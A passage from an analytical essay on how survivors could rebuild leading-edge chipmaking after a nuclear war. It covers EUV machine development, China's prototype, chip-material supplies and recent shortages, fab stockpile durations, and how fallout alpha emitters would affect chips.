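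The later part of the history is a better guide, because by then ASML had a machine and needed to make it useful. The main difficulty was the light source. Farrar, describing an early stage, reports five sources in chipmakers' fabs that delivered 20 watts each, too little for manufacturing, and were available up to 70% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives further figures from those years and warns that companies measured power in different ways, so the table shows only the general trend:

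| Year | Power of the light source | Stage of development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 watt | ASML's first prototype machine | ASML |
| 2012 | Up to 11 watts | Early machines exposing wafers | Tom's Hardware |
| 2013 | About 40 watts | Extended tests | Tom's Hardware |
| About 2018 | More than 250 watts | Start of volume production | ASML |
| 2025 | 1,000 watts | Demonstration | ASML |

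Getting from a prototype to a machine for volume production thus took eight years, even with every supplier in business and large chipmakers waiting to buy. Wider use took longer. ASML had been shipping the machines since 2013, but ASML (2017) counted only 15 running in the field in 2017.

High NA is a second example. ASML's chief executive describes almost ten years of work before the company delivered the first production version to its full specification in 2025. It took that long even though ASML was improving its own technology and could reuse many parts. Intel began using High NA for some layers of a processor in volume production in 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

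Survivors could save some of this time by accepting a slow machine. ASML needed a 250-watt light source because a chipmaker that pays $200 million for a machine has to print many wafers with it. With a 10-watt source, the machine that supported 600,000 processors a year would support about 25,000. If, in addition, only 2% of the chips worked, that would fall to about 1,000, which might still be useful to a hospital network or to an AI whose old processors were failing. The mirrors and stages would still have to be precise, because the layers have to line up.

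They could also use a different light source. Some of ASML's early machines had a source that made the plasma with an electric discharge instead of a large carbon dioxide laser. According to Tom's Hardware, early demonstration equipment with such sources reached about 10 watts in 2007. In Japan, Gigaphoton developed a laser source independently of ASML and reached 118 watts in a ten-minute test in late 2014. Particle accelerators can also produce EUV light, and one that survived at a research laboratory might supply a few machines if people built the fab around it. Although several groups have found ways to make the light, Zeiss is the only company that has made mirrors good enough for a production machine.

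### China's attempt to build its own machine

The closest present-day comparison to building EUV machines again is a state programme in China, which cannot buy them because of export controls. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. According to Asia Times, engineers completed it in early 2025, it fills nearly an entire factory floor, and Huawei coordinates the thousands of engineers on the project. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

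China's project to build an EUV machine has an official target of 2028 for working chips, but people close to it consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that the prototype was still years from production in July 2026. A Chinese company had just begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water, according to the same article. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the machines needed more testing. ASML has sold immersion machines for about two decades.

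More recently, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware reports that the source produces more than 15 watts, can run for over 100 hours and uses 90% domestic components, but that the company needs another three to five years to bring its technology to market. The company appears to measure the power at the plasma. If about a tenth of the light reached the scanner, as in ASML's source, the scanner would receive about 1.5 watts, roughly what ASML's prototype had in 2010.

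Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that China could probably demonstrate a single machine but was unlikely to have one fit for volume production within a decade. He noted that the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never succeeded with EUV. Their failure is weaker evidence against China's chances than it seems, because both companies could stop when the cost became too high, and the Chinese government has a stronger reason to continue.

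China has several advantages that survivors in the destroyed case might lack. Its industry is intact, and it has recruited former ASML engineers. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that the project salvages parts from older machines and buys others second-hand through middlemen. Secrecy hinders the project because its teams don't know what the others are doing, whereas survivors could share everything they knew. If the Shenzhen project survived the war, with its engineers and some of its suppliers, the world would have a second place to start from.

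### Mirrors, measuring instruments and drawings

The mirrors are probably the hardest part to re-create. TechRepublic calls them one of the biggest hurdles for the Chinese project, and Ahn also considers the optics one of the main difficulties.

Under a standard rule in optics, an image stays sharp if the typical error in the light waves is below a fourteenth of the wavelength. For EUV, that limit is just under one nanometre. An error in a mirror's surface counts double because the light travels the extra distance twice. If six mirrors project the image and their errors are random, the combined error is about 2.4 times that of one mirror (the square root of six). Each surface can therefore be wrong by only about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, over a mirror that can be tens of centimetres across. For DUV light, the limit would be 14 times looser.

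To polish a mirror this well, opticians measure it, remove a little material where it is too high, and measure it again. They cannot correct an error that their instruments do not detect. The instruments also contain precise optics, so survivors who had lost both the instruments and the polishing skill would have to improve the two together, step by step. Losing the instruments would therefore be nearly as serious as losing the skill. If either survived, it would speed up the recovery of the other.

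Mirrors could survive inside machines that had failed for other reasons. Those in the scanner should last much longer than the collector mirrors, which face the plasma. A workshop could reuse the surviving mirrors in a rebuilt machine or study them to check its own mirror-making methods.

Losing the drawings would be less damaging, but still a serious setback. Suppliers design many of the parts they make for ASML, so ASML's own archive would not be enough. Even as a prosperous company that has never closed, ASML has lost knowledge of the PAS 5500, a DUV machine it introduced in the early 1990s. Nearly all of these machines are still in use, and ASML has been working for about ten years to keep them running until at least 2035. It has had to recover missing documentation, reverse-engineer its own parts and replace obsolete electronics while the engineers who knew the machine retired.

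The skills of trained opticians can't be copied, but drawings and software can easily be copied in advance, and a surviving machine can replace some of them, as the Chinese project shows. Companies could keep sealed copies of their designs in several countries at little cost, although ASML has already had technology stolen and so has good reason to limit the number of copies.

Once survivors again had a working precision industry, about ten years might be enough to build a slow EUV machine that printed usable chips, provided some of Zeiss's opticians and instruments had survived. A much shorter time is unlikely, given China's progress and the eight years ASML took to go from prototype to volume production. If the opticians and instruments were both gone, 20 years or more would be a better guess, because survivors would have to learn to make the mirrors before they could find the machine's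 other problems.

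## Gases, chemicals, quartz and wafers

An EUV machine cannot make chips without wafers, photoresist and a long list of gases and acids. A fab uses these up every day, so even an undamaged fab can run only as long as its stocks and deliveries last. Most of the materials start out as something common, such as sand, air or natural gas, and the hard part is removing the impurities.

### Parts per billion and trillion

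One part per billion is one gram of impurity in a thousand tonnes of material, and one part per trillion is one gram in a million tonnes. Suppliers also express purity as a number of nines. Helium of "six nines", or 6N, is 99.9999% pure, so it contains one part per million of impurities.

Chips need such purity because tiny additions determine how silicon conducts. A typical wafer contains about 25 parts per billion of deliberately added boron, and one part per billion of a similar element as an impurity would change that dose by 4%. Metals such as iron and copper do harm at much lower levels because they let current leak. Polysilicon for chips therefore contains only about ten parts per trillion of impurities (eleven nines purity), and the best acids contain less than about ten parts per trillion of each metal. The water used to rinse wafers must be about as pure as the acids. Radioactive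 impurities have separate limits.

Impurities can be expensive even when every company involved is competent. In January 2019, TSMC found that a batch of photoresist contained an unwanted polymer. It scrapped the affected wafers and estimated that it lost about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

### Helium, neon and the fluorine gases

Helium cools the wafer during etching by flowing through the narrow gap between the wafer and its holder, as TrendForce's *Under Qatar’s Shadow* (2026) explains. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* adds that fabs use it to cool EUV machines, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals during deposition. At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, 40 to 50% of the machines use helium, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

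Gas companies separate helium from natural gas, but only a few gas fields contain enough to justify extracting it. The world produced roughly 190 million cubic metres in 2025, including about 81 million in the United States and 63 million in Qatar. Other unreactive gases cost far more or conduct heat less well, so fabs mostly have to use less helium or recycle it. TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026) cites a report that TSMC's leading fabs recover 80 to 90% of their helium. Samsung is further behind, with a recycling system on only some of its production lines. It projects that installing the system on all of them would cut its total helium use by 18.6%.

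Helium keeps much longer as a gas in a sealed tank than as a liquid. Ships carry it as a liquid near absolute zero, in containers that can hold it for 35 to 40 days according to Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l’hélium*, or about 45 according to Tom's Hardware. After that, the helium warms, expands and has to be vented. The gas leaks from a sealed tank at 0.1 to 1% a month, or at most about 11% a year, according to the head of a materials consultancy quoted in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. Compressed gas takes up about four times as much space as the liquid and needs heavy cylinders, but a fab that expected to be cut off could store helium that way.

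Neon is the main gas in DUV lasers. EUV light sources do not need it, but a leading-edge fab prints many of its layers with DUV machines. Air contains about 18 parts per million of neon, which companies collect at large air-separation plants, often next to steelworks that need the oxygen. No other gas works as well in these lasers, but fabs can recycle neon, and it keeps almost indefinitely in a sealed cylinder.

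Chipmakers use fluorine gases, made from the mineral fluorspar, to etch wafers, clean deposition machines and deposit metal. Nitrogen trifluoride cleans the machines' chambers, and tungsten hexafluoride deposits the tungsten in a chip's smallest electrical contacts. Powell, in the newsletter essay *Ever heard of Fluorspar?*, puts China's share at about 60% of fluorspar mining, 60 to 65% of nitrogen trifluoride capacity and roughly half of tungsten hexafluoride capacity. He also writes that safety codes limit fabs to weeks of stock, and that a new supplier takes 9 to 24 months to qualify. He cites no source for these last two figures, but they are plausible, since the gases are toxic or corrosive and a fab has to test a new supply on real wafers. Fluorine made on site can replace nitrogen trifluoride for cleaning, but replacing tungsten means changing the chip's design and some of the machines.

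### Hydrofluoric acid and photoresist

Hydrofluoric acid is the only common acid that dissolves silicon oxide but hardly any silicon, so chipmakers use it to clean wafers and remove oxide films. Chemical companies heat fluorspar with sulphuric acid to make hydrogen fluoride, then purify it and dissolve it in very pure water to make the acid. The first step is old and widespread, but the purification is a speciality of firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. The acid is stable but slowly picks up impurities from its container, so an old batch may be too dirty for leading-edge chips but still good enough for simpler ones.

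In the most common type of photoresist for fine layers, light releases a little acid inside the resist. When the wafer is heated, each acid molecule triggers many reactions that change whether the developing fluid can dissolve the film. This amplification makes the resist sensitive enough to print quickly, but it also makes it vulnerable to traces of ammonia in the air, which can spoil it, and to slow changes in the bottle. The resist typically lasts six months to a year in cold storage.

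Japanese firms make nearly all EUV resist, as Tung's survey showed. PMMA, the plastic in acrylic glass, also responds to EUV light and could serve as a substitute resist. Researchers have used it for decades. It is less sensitive than commercial resists, so exposures take longer, and it withstands etching poorly. A fab that relied on it would have to change its process and accept more defects.

### Quartz, polysilicon and wafers

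Crystal growers melt polysilicon at over 1,400°C in a quartz crucible, which slowly dissolves into the silicon along with any impurities it contains. Because only a little of the quartz dissolves, it can be less pure than the polysilicon, with some ten to twenty parts per million of impurities. Very few natural deposits are that pure. The best known are at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, produce most of the world's supply. A crucible for chip-grade silicon usually cracks as it cools and can be used only once, so growers need a constant supply. They could use synthetic quartz, made from distilled silicon compounds, but it costs more.

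Quartz sand, polysilicon and wafers in sealed boxes keep for years, although old wafers may need to be cleaned or polished again. Most polysilicon is made for solar panels and is not pure enough for chips. The few large makers of chip-grade polysilicon include Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the United States and Tokuyama in Japan.

A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the 23,000 wafers a year that one EUV machine could support would weigh about three tonnes and fill fewer than a thousand boxes of 25. A modest warehouse could hold enough for decades. Wafers would be among the easiest things for a country to stockpile in case it lost its chip suppliers.

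### Four shortages

Chipmakers have faced four serious threats to these materials since 2019.

| Shortage | Supply affected | Length | Known effect on chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's export controls on South Korea | Over 90% of South Korea's high-end photoresist and over 40% of its hydrogen fluoride | July 2019 to March 2023 | No stoppage |
| Ukrainian neon | About half of the world's chip-grade neon | From March 2022, with prices easing within about a year | No large fab cut production |
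| Hurricane Helene at Spruce Pine | Most of the world's high-purity quartz (common estimates are 70 to 90%) | A few weeks from late September 2024 | None |
| Qatari helium | About 30% of world helium | From March 2026, unresolved in late November | No known stoppage |

In 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and a plastic film for displays to South Korea, but it did not ban exports. Hydrogen fluoride shipments fell almost to zero that August, but Japan approved its first photoresist shipments the same month. Samsung also bought resist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and Korean firms expanded their own production of pure hydrogen fluoride. The controls lasted almost four years, but the worst of the disruption lasted only months.

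Neon was a harder test because two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, actually stopped production when Russia invaded. Neon prices had soared after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and many chipmakers had since built up stocks, reduced their use or found other suppliers. Chinese producers could fill much of the gap. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, the shortage also led South Korea to develop its own production.

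The hurricane is the least informative case because it damaged roads, railways and power lines more than the quartz plants, and crucible makers had enough stock to last through the interruption.

### The loss of Qatari helium

Iranian strikes and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped Qatar's helium exports in early March 2026. About 200 of the special containers were stranded near the strait, and the consultant Phil Kornbluth expected moving and refilling them to take months, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026). Further strikes in March damaged the gas plant at Ras Laffan, where Qatar makes its helium. Spot helium prices had tripled by October.

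Taiwan was badly exposed to any disruption of Qatari supply. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. A Taiwanese report relayed by TrendForce puts the share for helium at only about 30%. The higher figure seems more accurate, since Oman Observer also reports that most of Taiwan's helium came from Qatar. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar.

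Both countries switched suppliers within months. The gas companies Linde and Air Products, which get their helium mainly from the United States, signed additional long-term agreements with Samsung and SK hynix at higher prices. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). CBS News reports that US helium exports rose by 70%. On 10 July, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own users (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*).

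The shortage had not ended by late November. The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026) reports that Qatar was shipping about half as much liquefied natural gas as before the war, mostly in tankers that had switched off their tracking signals, and that repairs would take three to five years. Helium is a by-product of that gas, so Qatari helium production could take as long to recover fully. Kornbluth was more hopeful in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), saying the shortage would probably end at once if the strait opened.

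No fab is known to have cut production for lack of helium. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions as of the end of July. In November a chemistry professor told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any plant shutting down, though one of Polar's three suppliers was rationing its supply. Some fabs may still have lost output, because companies rarely announce small losses. Memory chips were very scarce in 2026, but Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* attributes the shortage to demand from AI companies and too few factories.

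Chipmakers could escape a helium shortage this large if they were supplied first. Algérie360 gives the world's effective production capacity before the war as about 207 million cubic metres a year and demand as about 176 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, capacity falls to 144 million, which leaves a gap of 32 million, or 18% of demand. Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium, so if they got all they wanted, everyone else would have to manage with 23% less.

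A University of Chicago laboratory that uses helium in cancer drug research was offered half as much as it had received the year before and had to choose which machines to sacrifice. Chipmakers can easily outbid such users because helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of manufacturing a wafer, so even tripling its price adds less than 2%. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) had predicted in April that chipmakers' high profits would protect them in this way, while acknowledging little knowledge of helium.

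### Would the same methods work after a nuclear war?

One reading of these episodes is that chipmakers cope very well with shortages. Hutcheson's *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect* (2026) looked at nine major supply disasters in the industry's history. In the twelve months after each, chip revenue, units sold and prices were on average slightly above their five-year moving averages. Hutcheson credits the industry's supply chain managers for this.

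Hutcheson's comparison could hide some damage, because the moving average is centred on the month in question, so a long slump after the disaster would lower the average too. He also concedes that the monthly differences may be noise. But a collapse would still show up in the comparison, and he found none.

The managers may instead have succeeded because they had stocks to use while they looked for new suppliers, and because undamaged suppliers and ships were available. A global nuclear war would leave them the stocks in any surviving fab, but could eliminate most of the suppliers and shipping. It would also threaten supplies of many materials at once. Even the regional war of 2026 led South Korea to investigate its supplies of 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment, including bromine, 90% of which it imports from Israel. After a nuclear war, almost every government would fear a long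 shortage and might ban exports, as China did, to keep what it had.

I find the second reading more convincing for the first year or so after a war, with the large exception that demand would also collapse.

 

The world's chipmakers use perhaps 35 million cubic metres of helium a year, less than half of US production in 2025. If only a few American fabs survived, they would need a small fraction of that, and trucks could deliver it. However, CBS News reports that most US helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, so losing it could undo the advantage. Fewer fabs would also need much less polysilicon, quartz and neon. Lower demand helps much less with EUV photoresist, because someone still has to be able to make it.

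### How many weeks a cut-off fab could run

The figures below assume that a leading-edge fab survives with its staff, power and machines, but all deliveries stop. The helium stock is the "more than two months" that TrendForce reports for TSMC. Winbond, a Taiwanese memory maker, says it usually holds one to two quarters' supply of critical gases and materials, and the neon stock is the upper end of that range. Four weeks is one interpretation of Powell's "weeks". The figures for photoresist and wafers are illustrative assumptions.

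| Input | Weeks at full speed | Weeks at a quarter of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrofluoric acid and fluorine gases | 4 | 16 |
| Helium | 9 | 36 |
| EUV photoresist | 10 | 26 (then it spoils) |
| Wafers | 13 | 52 |
| Neon | 26 | 104 |

The fluorine chemicals run out first, after four weeks. Slowing production makes stocks last longer, but by less than the table suggests, because a fab uses some gas for purging and cleaning even when it makes few chips. Helium could run out first instead in a fab that recycles little and has a smaller stock. Richard Brook, a helium consultant, says chipmakers can keep only about six weeks' worth. Some companies report much larger stocks, such as six months' worth in South Korea, but these may include gas that suppliers hold for them.

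Four weeks is less than the eleven or so that a wafer spends in the fab, so no wafer started after the cut-off would be finished. Managers could finish more wafers by starting no new ones and saving the chemicals for those nearest completion. SemiAnalysis describes a very large fab with 250,000 wafers in progress. If it carried on as usual for four weeks, it would finish about 91,000 of them. Saving the chemicals this way would let it finish about 213,000, assuming that each week of processing uses equal amounts. The last of these would take more than nine weeks, so helium and photoresist would have to last that long too, but the fab would use them more slowly as the line emptied.

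The first input to run out may be easier to replace than others. A cut-off fab in Arizona could look for ordinary hydrogen fluoride in North America, where Mexico mines about 15% of the world's fluorspar, but local chemists would have to purify it. That might take a year or two, judging by how long it takes to qualify a new supplier in peacetime. Photoresist would be harder to replace, because its makers keep their recipes secret and buy many of the ingredients from other specialists. The fab might not have to start from nothing, since the Japanese resist maker JSR owns an Oregon company, Inpria, that developed a tin-based EUV resist.

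In the destroyed case, survivors would have to rebuild most of these industries. The processes for distilling silicon compounds, separating neon from air and purifying acid are well documented, and a country with a working chemical industry could probably restore them within a few years, first at lower purity and then at higher. This work could proceed alongside work on the EUV machines, which would take much longer, so these materials would probably not delay the first new leading-edge chip. EUV photoresist is the most likely exception, because chemists need a working EUV light source to test it and could not finish developing it until the machine builders had one.

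## Whether fallout would spoil chip materials

Chipmakers know how to remove ordinary impurities, but a nuclear war would also spread fallout, the radioactive material that comes down after a nuclear explosion. Fallout could cause errors in finished chips, contaminate chemicals as any other dirt would, or expose workers to radiation. The National Academies review of nuclear war did not cover fallout. The best evidence on materials comes from engineers who have dealt with radioactive contamination in chips since the 1970s.

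### How an alpha particle flips a bit

An alpha particle consists of two protons and two neutrons. Heavy atoms such as uranium and plutonium emit alpha particles when they decay, mostly with energies of 4 to 10 million electronvolts (MeV). In silicon the particle stops within 20 to 50 micrometres, according to *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, a set of lecture slides by Rauch, a retired IBM engineer. On the way it knocks electrons loose, and each electron leaves a gap, called a hole, that behaves like a positive charge.

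Freeing one electron-hole pair in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so a 5 MeV particle frees about 1.4 million pairs, with a charge of 220 femtocoulombs. If part of a circuit collects more than a certain amount, called its critical charge, a stored 1 becomes a 0 or the reverse, which is called a soft error. The chip is undamaged and works normally once it stores a correct value again.

Flipping a bit in older memory cells took around 50 femtocoulombs of charge, less than a quarter of what one alpha particle frees. Modern cells hold much less charge, but they are so small that they collect only a little of what the particle frees. Saltin, Elwailly and Wong (2022), in *FinFET and Nanowire SRAM Radiation Hardness Studies using Ab initio-TCAD Simulation Framework*, simulated memory cells of the 5-nanometre generation. In a cell with fin-shaped transistors, the type most leading-edge chips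 have used, 1.5 femtocoulombs per micrometre of track was enough to flip the bit at the weakest point. A 5 MeV alpha particle that stops after 25 micrometres frees an average of about nine femtocoulombs per micrometre. Cells with newer nanowire transistors needed three times as much charge per micrometre as the fin-shaped design at the same point, still less than an alpha particle supplies.

Modern chips are therefore still vulnerable, though a particle is less likely to hit a smaller cell. *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022) cites proton-beam tests in which 22-nanometre circuits with fin-shaped transistors had 1.5 to 4 times fewer soft errors than 32-nanometre circuits with flat ones.

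Most of the radiation from fallout is beta particles (fast electrons) and gamma rays. A beta particle travels several millimetres through silicon and a gamma ray several centimetres, so they spread their charge too thinly for any one cell to collect enough to cause an error.

### Uranium at Intel and polonium at IBM

In the late 1970s, a memory chip that Intel had introduced in 1974 began to make random errors. May and Woods (1979), in *Alpha-Particle-Induced Soft Errors in Dynamic Memories*, traced such errors to a few parts per million of uranium and thorium in packaging materials. Rauch reports that the ceramic supplier's plant in Colorado had used water contaminated by waste from a uranium mine upstream. In any thousand hours, between 1% and 3% of the chips had an error. At that rate, a half-megabyte memory made of a thousand such chips would have had an error every 33 to 100 hours.

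In 1987, one of IBM's memory chips suddenly showed a high error rate. Engineers found polonium-210, a strong alpha emitter, in the nitric acid used to make the chip. Before filling its bottles, the acid supplier blew out dust with air electrically charged by a faulty device containing polonium. Purifying the acid more thoroughly would not have helped, because it was contaminated after purification.

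Some contamination disappears if people wait. O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, in *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories*, describe an IBM experiment on memory chips that also contained polonium-210, which has a half-life of 138 days. They separated the causes of the errors with this formula:

error rate after t days = A × 2^(−t/138) + B + C

A is the initial error rate from polonium, B is the rate from long-lived alpha emitters and electronic noise, and C is the rate from fast neutrons, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. They measured the error rate in Vermont, again in Vermont two years later, and 200 metres underground in Kansas, where the rock blocked nearly all the neutrons and made C effectively zero. These three measurements let them solve for A, B and C. The rate in Vermont fell by nearly half over the two years because about 97% of the polonium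 decayed.

Survivors could store chips contaminated with polonium for two years and then use them, but storage would not help chips contaminated with plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years.

### How clean the materials have to be

Chipmakers measure alpha emission in particles per square centimetre per thousand hours. *Sources of Variability in Alpha Emissivity Measurements at LA and ULA Levels* (McNally, Coleman and colleagues, 2014) describes materials that emit between 2 and 50 as low-alpha and those that emit fewer than 2 as ultra-low-alpha. Intel's ceramic had emitted 200 to 700.

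If an ultra-low-alpha material emits one alpha particle per thousand hours from each square centimetre and covers an AI processor of eight square centimetres, the processor receives one particle every 125 hours.

Few of these strikes would cause an error. Based on Rauch's projections for an older type of memory, each megabit would have about 40 errors per billion hours at this level. In a processor with 50 megabytes (400 megabits) of built-in memory, alpha particles would cause one error about every seven years, while cosmic rays would cause about one a year. Material that emitted ten times as many alpha particles would only double the total error rate.

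Computers already tolerate larger differences than that. O'Gorman and colleagues found more than ten times as many errors from cosmic rays in Leadville, Colorado, at an altitude of 3.1 kilometres, as at sea level. In another of their tests, a later memory chip had 24 errors in four million chip-hours above ground and none in five million under 20 metres of rock. The chip's makers had evidently reduced alpha contamination so far that cosmic rays caused practically all the errors.

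Error correction allows for much dirtier materials. The usual scheme adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the computer correct one wrong bit and detect two. If contamination were 10,000 times as bad as in the ultra-low-alpha example, the processor's memory would have about four errors a day. The memory contains more than six million 64-bit words, so if the computer checked all of them daily, the chance of two of the day's errors being in the same word would be about one in a million. Designers also keep the bits of a word apart on the chip, so that one particle is unlikely to flip two of them.

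The rest of the processor is harder to protect because latches, the small circuits that hold values during a calculation, usually have no such correction. Rauch describes a hardened latch with about a hundredth of the usual error rate, but it needs twice the power and area. A processor with 10,000 times the normal contamination might therefore be usable only for work that somebody could check or repeat.

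### What fallout contains

*Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout*, a chapter of a standard handbook on nuclear weapons, explains that residual radiation comes mainly from fission products, the fragments of split atoms. A smaller part comes from unsplit uranium and plutonium, and from materials that neutrons made radioactive. Most fission products decay by emitting beta particles and gamma rays, according to SCOPE's *Radiological Dose Assessments*, part of an international study of nuclear war. Fission products include iodine-131, strontium-90 and caesium-137. Americium-241, which emits alpha particles, builds up over the years as one form of plutonium decays.

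The faster an alpha emitter decays, the smaller the amount that matters. The table gives the number of atoms on each square centimetre that would send 0.001 alpha particles an hour into a chip, assuming half the particles travel downwards.

| Substance | Half-life | Atoms per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Polonium-210 | 138 days | 10 |
| Americium-241 | 432 years | 11,000 |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,000 years | 600,000 |
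| Uranium-238 | 4.5 billion years | 110 billion |

Fabs usually try to keep ordinary metals below a few billion atoms per square centimetre, so the limit for plutonium is thousands of times stricter.

A large war could far exceed it. Suppose the war releases 1,000 megatons of fission energy, roughly five times the total from all atmospheric tests, and each fission leaves one atom of plutonium-239, a 1950s rule that is probably too high. If the plutonium settled evenly over half of the northern hemisphere, it would send about 180 alpha particles an hour into each square centimetre beneath it. A bare chip outdoors would receive 180,000 times the dose in the ultra-low-alpha example, and far more near a bomb that exploded at ground level. Cleaning systems would have to keep nearly all of the plutonium away from the chip.

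### Caesium as an ordinary impurity

Radioactive substances can also do chemical harm, but there is usually too little of them to do so. Caesium-137, for example, has a half-life of 30 years, so one megabecquerel (a million decays per second) requires about 1.4 × 10^15 atoms, which weigh only 0.3 micrograms.

If that caesium dissolved in a tonne of water, each litre would contain 1,000 becquerels, a hundred times the World Health Organization's guidance level for drinking water. Yet the caesium would make up only 0.3 parts per trillion by weight, below the limit of ten parts per trillion for a metal in the best acids. Instruments could easily detect fallout far too dilute to matter chemically. The soil and soot that came down with it would cause more trouble in a fab.

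Fallout would not expose photoresist either. EUV light typically gives the resist a dose of about a million gray (the unit of absorbed radiation). Five gray can kill a person, so workers would have to leave long before the radiation affected the resist.

### Air, water, metals and solder

Fallout in the air consists mostly of particles, which fabs already filter out. A good final filter lets through about five in a million. If the plutonium in the example above had to pass through one, the alpha particles would fall from 180 an hour to about 0.0009. Wafers also spend most of their time in sealed boxes and machines. Iodine vapour can pass through a particle filter, but charcoal catches it. Iodine-131 also emits no alpha particles and has a half-life of only eight days.

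Water treatment would remove most of the fallout that dissolved in the water. Membranes hold back particles and many dissolved substances. The water then flows through ion-exchange resin, whose beads swap harmless ions for dissolved metals such as caesium and strontium. If each of three stages removed 99% of the contamination, a millionth would remain. No filter can remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because it is part of the water, but its beta particles are too weak to matter to a chip. The filters and resins would collect radioactivity, so workers would need to check them before handling and store them safely afterwards.

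Distillation works well for silicon compounds and many acids, because caesium and plutonium salts stay behind when the liquid boils. As the IBM case showed, suppliers also have to protect the product after its last purification. Materials sealed before the war would be safe if workers cleaned the containers before opening them.

Melting removes some of the radioactive contamination from metals. When steelmakers melt contaminated scrap, most of the caesium boils off into the dust, and plutonium and uranium collect in the slag. Radioactive cobalt stays in the steel, but it emits beta particles and gamma rays rather than alpha particles, and steel does not go into the chip. Electrical refining removes many impurities from the copper used in a chip's wiring.

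Solder needs more care because it sits very close to the transistors. Its main radioactive contaminant is natural lead-210, which decays into polonium-210. Ordinary lead solder emits 20 to 100 alpha particles per thousand hours, according to Rauch. Fallout would add little lead-210, so survivors could use existing low-alpha solders or older lead in which the lead-210 has decayed. A polymer layer between the chip and the board also blocks particles from the board and some from the solder.

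Fallout is most likely to get into a chip through the ceramic, solder and polymer, because their suppliers may have much simpler air and water treatment than a fab.

### Fogged film, old steel and Fukushima

This kind of contamination reached a factory after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. Kodak's customers complained of fogged X-ray film, and its physicist Julian Webb traced the spots to cardboard packaging from a mill in Indiana, more than 1,600 kilometres from the test. Rain had washed fallout into the river that supplied the mill's water. Film is sensitive to beta particles, so it was much easier to spoil than a chip would be. The case still shows that a supplier's materials can bring contamination into a factory that is itself clean.

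Steel is another example. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 the air contained traces of fallout, which ended up in the steel. Physicists who needed very sensitive radiation detectors therefore used low-background steel, often from ships that had sunk before the first nuclear explosions. Airborne radioactivity has now fallen enough that new steel is suitable for most of these uses.

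Chipmakers never needed such steel for their products. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, dates atmospheric testing from 1945 to 1980, so the chip industry developed during those years. The contamination that May and Woods found came from natural uranium and thorium. This is good evidence that distant fallout need not stop chip production. However, chips were much simpler then, and a war would release its fallout within days instead of over 35 years.

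The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident happened when the chip industry was closer to today's. Shin-Etsu had a large wafer plant about 80 kilometres from the reactors, and the chipmaker Renesas had a fab about 120 kilometres away. The earthquake stopped production at both plants, but they restarted within months, and neither is known to have lost production to radioactive contamination. However, the reactors released mostly iodine and caesium and very little plutonium, so the accident hardly tested the danger from alpha emitters.

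### The cost of testing

Checking for alpha emitters is slow because clean materials emit so few alpha particles. McNally and colleagues measured their cleanest samples for 168 hours each and discarded the first 48 hours of data, so that traces of the radioactive gas radon could decay. A 300-millimetre wafer emitting 0.001 particles per square centimetre per hour would emit about 85 in the remaining 120 hours, enough to measure its activity to within about 11%. *Enhancing Material Screening at Boulby Underground Laboratory* (2024) describes 500-hour measurements of an empty detector, which were needed to find out how many particles come from the instrument itself.

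At a week per sample, one instrument can check about 50 samples a year. A rebuilt industry with hundreds of suppliers would need dozens of instruments or have to test only the most important materials. The instruments would also have to give consistent results. McNally and colleagues report that laboratories' results for the same low-alpha sample differed by a factor of two or more in an earlier comparison that used mostly older counters. Newer counters have largely solved this problem.

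Testing a sample could miss fallout concentrated in a few highly radioactive specks. A one-micrometre speck of pure plutonium oxide would send about 22 alpha particles an hour into a chip, thousands of times as many as the whole chip should receive. But a speck that large is many times as wide as the finest lines in a leading-edge circuit, so it would often ruin the chip just as ordinary dust does. The fab's filters and inspections are designed to stop such particles.

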